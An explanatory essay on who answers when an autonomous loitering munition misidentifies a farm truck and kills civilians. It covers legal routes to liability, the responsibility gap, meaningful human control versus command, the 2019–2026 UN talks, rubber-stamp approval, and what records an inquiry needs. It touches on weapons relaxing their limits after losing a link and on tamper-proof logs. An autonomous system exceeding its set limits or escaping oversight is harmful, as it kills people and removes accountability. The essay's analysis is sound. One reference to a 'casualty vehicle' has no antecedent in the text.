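Suppose the battalion gives the captain a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. He orders it to destroy enemy army trucks on the east road between 06:00 and 06:30, and a corporal launches it. Jamming cuts the link at 06:10. At 06:18 the munition hits a canvas-covered farm truck and kills a family of four. In the battalion's tests at dawn, the software had mistaken one in twelve covered farm trucks for army trucks.

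| Route | What a court would have to find | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the captain failed to prevent or punish | Nobody, because neither the corporal nor the munition committed a crime |
| The order itself | The captain ordered an unlawful attack with the required intent | Nobody, because he meant to hit army trucks |
| Recklessness in deployment | He knew of a serious risk to civilians and took it without justification | The captain, if he had seen the test results |
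| State responsibility | The attack broke the state's obligations | The state |
| The supplier's liability | A defect caused the deaths, and no immunity applies | Possibly the supplier |

If the captain had sent the munition to kill the family, the law would hold him responsible as if he had shot them himself, and the munition's autonomy would be no defence.

Recklessness depends on what he knew. One in twelve may sound like a small risk, but it applies to each truck. If ten covered farm trucks pass before any army truck does, and the errors are independent, the chance that the munition attacks one of them is

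1 − (11/12)^10 = 0.58

A captain who knew both the error rate and the morning traffic took a much larger risk than a first reading of the test report suggests. He still might not be guilty before the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. National military law can go further, and the American code also punishes neglect of duty. If the test report never reached the captain, investigators should turn to whoever approved the munition and failed to pass on the warning.

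A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under a rule from the Hague Convention of 1907, it is responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. Victims' relatives would still have to show a breach, and an honest mistake made after reasonable precautions may not count as one. They may also find no court that will hear their claims. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. A US appeals court rejected the relatives' claims against both the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

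### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm that nobody could predict or control well enough to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. He argued that it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned of the system's limits, or the commanding officer, who can't control which target it picks, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. He held that fighting justly requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for deaths, so an army should not use a weapon that leaves nobody in that position.

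The usual reply is that a chain of human decisions lies behind every strike. Here, engineers chose the pictures that trained the munition's software, testers measured its errors, an officer accepted those errors, and the captain sent the munition to a road that farmers use.

That is true, but it shows only that people helped cause the deaths, not that any of them is culpable. In Devitt's summary of the ordinary conditions for moral blame, a person is to blame only if they were free to decide, had the knowledge and ability to do so, and could foresee the consequences reasonably well. Everyone in the chain might fail one of these conditions. The engineers didn't know that the army would use the munition at dawn, the testers reported the problem, the officer who approved it assumed that crews would read the report, and the captain never received it.

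A mistaken strike can end with nobody held responsible even when people, rather than autonomous weapons, make every decision. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people had followed the wrong car for about eight hours. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Autonomy probably widens the existing gap. Investigators of the Kabul strike could at least ask the people who chose the target why they believed what they did, but after the strike on the farm truck, the nearest person they can ask is a captain who never saw the truck.

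An army can narrow the gap by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. If a named officer must read the test report and decide whether the munition may fly, failing to read it is a breach of duty. If she reads it and makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly, she must explain the decision but may not deserve punishment. Some deaths will still have no culprit, as some do now, and the state should compensate the families anyway.

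### Control or command

Much of the debate about a commander's duties concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners made popular in 2013. In an influential 2015 account, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre say this control requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, that they have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that the weapons be tested and their operators trained.

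Devitt and Hepworth et al. both propose "meaningful human command" as an alternative or supplement to meaningful human control, but mean different things by it. For Devitt, command secures responsibility for how people use a machine "without necessarily requiring constant direct control". The commander earns that responsibility by working through the likely decisions beforehand and signing an advance control directive. Hepworth et al. start from mission command. They think meaningful human control assumes that a person micromanages a machine with little autonomy, and therefore limits more capable machines as the person's role moves from control to command.

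In Devitt's version, an investigator would compare the machine's actions with a signed document. Hepworth and colleagues let the machine depart from the plan to serve the commander's intent, so the investigator would also have to judge whether it interpreted that intent sensibly. The commander would then be answerable for how somebody else's software interpreted the intent.

The best argument for the change is jamming, because requiring that a person be able to intervene throughout an attack would exclude any weapon that has to work without a communications link, however narrow its task. Speed is another reason. Devitt points out that soldiers can train quick ethical reactions, for instance by practising first aid on their own wounded even when it delays the mission, but that careful deliberation can't be hurried in the same way. If a ship has seconds to stop a missile, people have to deliberate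 beforehand. She adds that armed forces have used software to control weapons for more than forty years.

Armies also already assign responsibility without constant control. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, says that a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and that her role is to decide and lead. None of these requires her to watch every movement. A captain who sends a lieutenant out of sight remains responsible for the mission.

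But when the captain delegates to a lieutenant, a second person can also be held responsible. The lieutenant has a conscience and faces a court martial if she commits a crime. The captain loses that safeguard when he delegates to a machine, so he should have to know more about the machine and set it tighter limits than he would for her. Advocates of meaningful human command can accept this, but the phrase doesn't require it. An army short of operators could use the phrase to justify less supervision even where the radio works and there is plenty of time.

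The proposal also assumes that machines can follow intent. They can work within stated limits, but it is much less certain that they can use a purpose to decide what to do in an unforeseen situation, as shown in the comparison of the mission command principles. This is a serious objection to Hepworth and colleagues' version and a smaller one to Devitt's, which depends less on interpretation. Devitt leaves open whether machines are predictable enough and accepts that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges in use.

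Meaningful human control is also less rigid than its critics suggest. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that a system can be under such control without a person steering it. They set two conditions: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The captain who never got the test report would fail the second condition. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, likewise counts a user's working understanding of the weapon as a key part of meaningful human control and says accountability is impossible without that control.

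Whichever phrase an army adopts, it should use direct control wherever there is time and a working link, and rely on advance command only where there isn't. The commander should have to record why direct control was impossible, so that a measure to save staff isn't mistaken for a military necessity.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which calls for accountability through, among other things, "a responsible chain of human command and control". The wording puts people in command of the weapon but does not specify what they must know or when they must decide.

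The Group of Governmental Experts, which does the detailed work, later adopted the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the kind of control vary with the situation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target. If states answer yes, the UN's idea of control would come close to Devitt's idea of command.

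The wording also became weaker. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate control and judgement. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS says only that such control and judgement "is needed", and that states "should" secure it. Its suggested measures include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a restriction that stops the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. A weapon that relaxed its limits when its link failed, as the casualty vehicle did, would probably violate that restriction. The draft keeps the 2019 chain of command and adds that states must have effective ways to investigate incidents.

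On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a final report by consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its human operator. In a UN transcript, the chair explains how this applies to groups of targets. If people pick out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group. If they name a class and the system decides which members to strike, the system still counts as autonomous. The captain's munition falls into the second case because he named army trucks and left it to find them.

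The final report seems to have dropped "context-appropriate". The chair and Turkey both refer to "control and human judgment". Turkey said for the record that it doesn't read these words as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant direct control at every phase. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took much the same view.

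The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for more in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. The restriction would protect the bus, but it would not have saved the family in the farm truck, because the captain had already limited his munition to army trucks and the software mislabeled the farm truck.

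The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the powers that opposed a treaty mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners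 called the mandate watered down.

A commander in December 2026 therefore has the general law of war and her own country's rules to go by, but the talks have produced no binding definition of how much control is enough.

### When approval is only nominal

A country can promise that a person approves every strike and still leave the decision to the machine. Approval is nominal when the person could not realistically have refused, because they had too little time, no information except the machine's, or no authority to refuse. Richard and colleagues warn that software agents make this more likely when they are too opaque or too fast to follow.

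In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the battery's software classified the aircraft as a missile. The battery's crew were in the loop, but they had about a minute to decide and very little basis for disagreeing with the software. The US Defense Science Board later noted that the system ran largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust its software.

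The number of targets an officer must rule on can make it impossible to check each one properly. If a headquarters expects her to rule on 240 proposed targets in eight hours, and a proper check takes ten minutes, she has time to check only 48. Whoever set the figure of 240 has in effect decided that at least 192 targets will go without a proper check, and should answer for that. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, who may have had little control over it.

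Records can expose the habit. If 5% of a machine's proposals are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that 100 in a row are all sound is

0.95^100 = 0.006

so an officer who has approved 100 without a rejection has almost certainly approved some bad ones. That alone doesn't make her negligent, since even a careful check misses some errors, but it should prompt her superior to look at how she works and how much time she gets.

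A commander's approval is more likely to be a real decision if she can see the evidence behind the machine's proposal, has a source that doesn't depend on the machine, and can refuse without having to justify the delay. When there is no time for these checks, the army should say that the machine decides within limits that a named commander set. That would be more honest than calling a button press human judgement, and it would direct an inquiry to the person who set the limits.

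### What an inquiry would need

An inquiry into the strike on the farm truck could establish little from the captain's memory alone, because he saw almost nothing. It would need records that people and machines made at the time.

| Record | What it would help settle |
|---|---|
| Every version of the order and limits, with the name of whoever changed them | Whether the captain had authorised strikes on covered trucks at dawn |
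| Test reports and warnings, with a list of who received and opened them | Whether he could have known about the error rate |
| Software version, settings and stored memory at launch | Whether the army had tested the munition in the form that flew |
| Camera pictures, with the label and confidence given to each | What the munition detected, and how uncertain its label was |
| Reports sent and received, and the state of the link | Whether anyone could have stopped it after 06:10 |
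| Approvals, rejections and overrides, with times and what was on the screen | Whether the people supervising it had a real chance to refuse |

The record should include cases where a person overrode a machine that was right. Otherwise, it will make human intervention look more reliable than it is.

Records can contradict honest witnesses. Some of the crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the Iranian aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's data showed that it had climbed steadily since take-off. Investigators could establish this because the system had recorded its measurements separately from what the crew said about them. A software agent's log should likewise keep measurements separate from the agent's reports about them, and neither the agent nor the unit under investigation should be able to change it.

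Long missions produce more data than anyone will read. Devitt suggests that a machine's logbook could condense uneventful hours and highlight changes, such as the loss of a sensor or an encounter with an unknown object. This would help a commander at sea, but the army should also keep the full record, because an event that looked trivial at the time may turn out to be the cause of a later problem.

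With networked weapons, according to EJIL: Talk!, the sensor that finds a target, the program that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next. The log therefore also has to show which components were used in each attack and who commanded each of them.

The captain's munition poses the hardest problem, because it destroys its memory when it explodes and jamming stops it from sending back its last pictures. The battalion can keep an exact copy of the software and settings from before launch, and investigators can run the copy on pictures of similar trucks in similar light. They would learn how often the software makes the mistake, but not what the munition saw at 06:18. A second drone filming from further back could record that, if the battalion can spare one and it returns.
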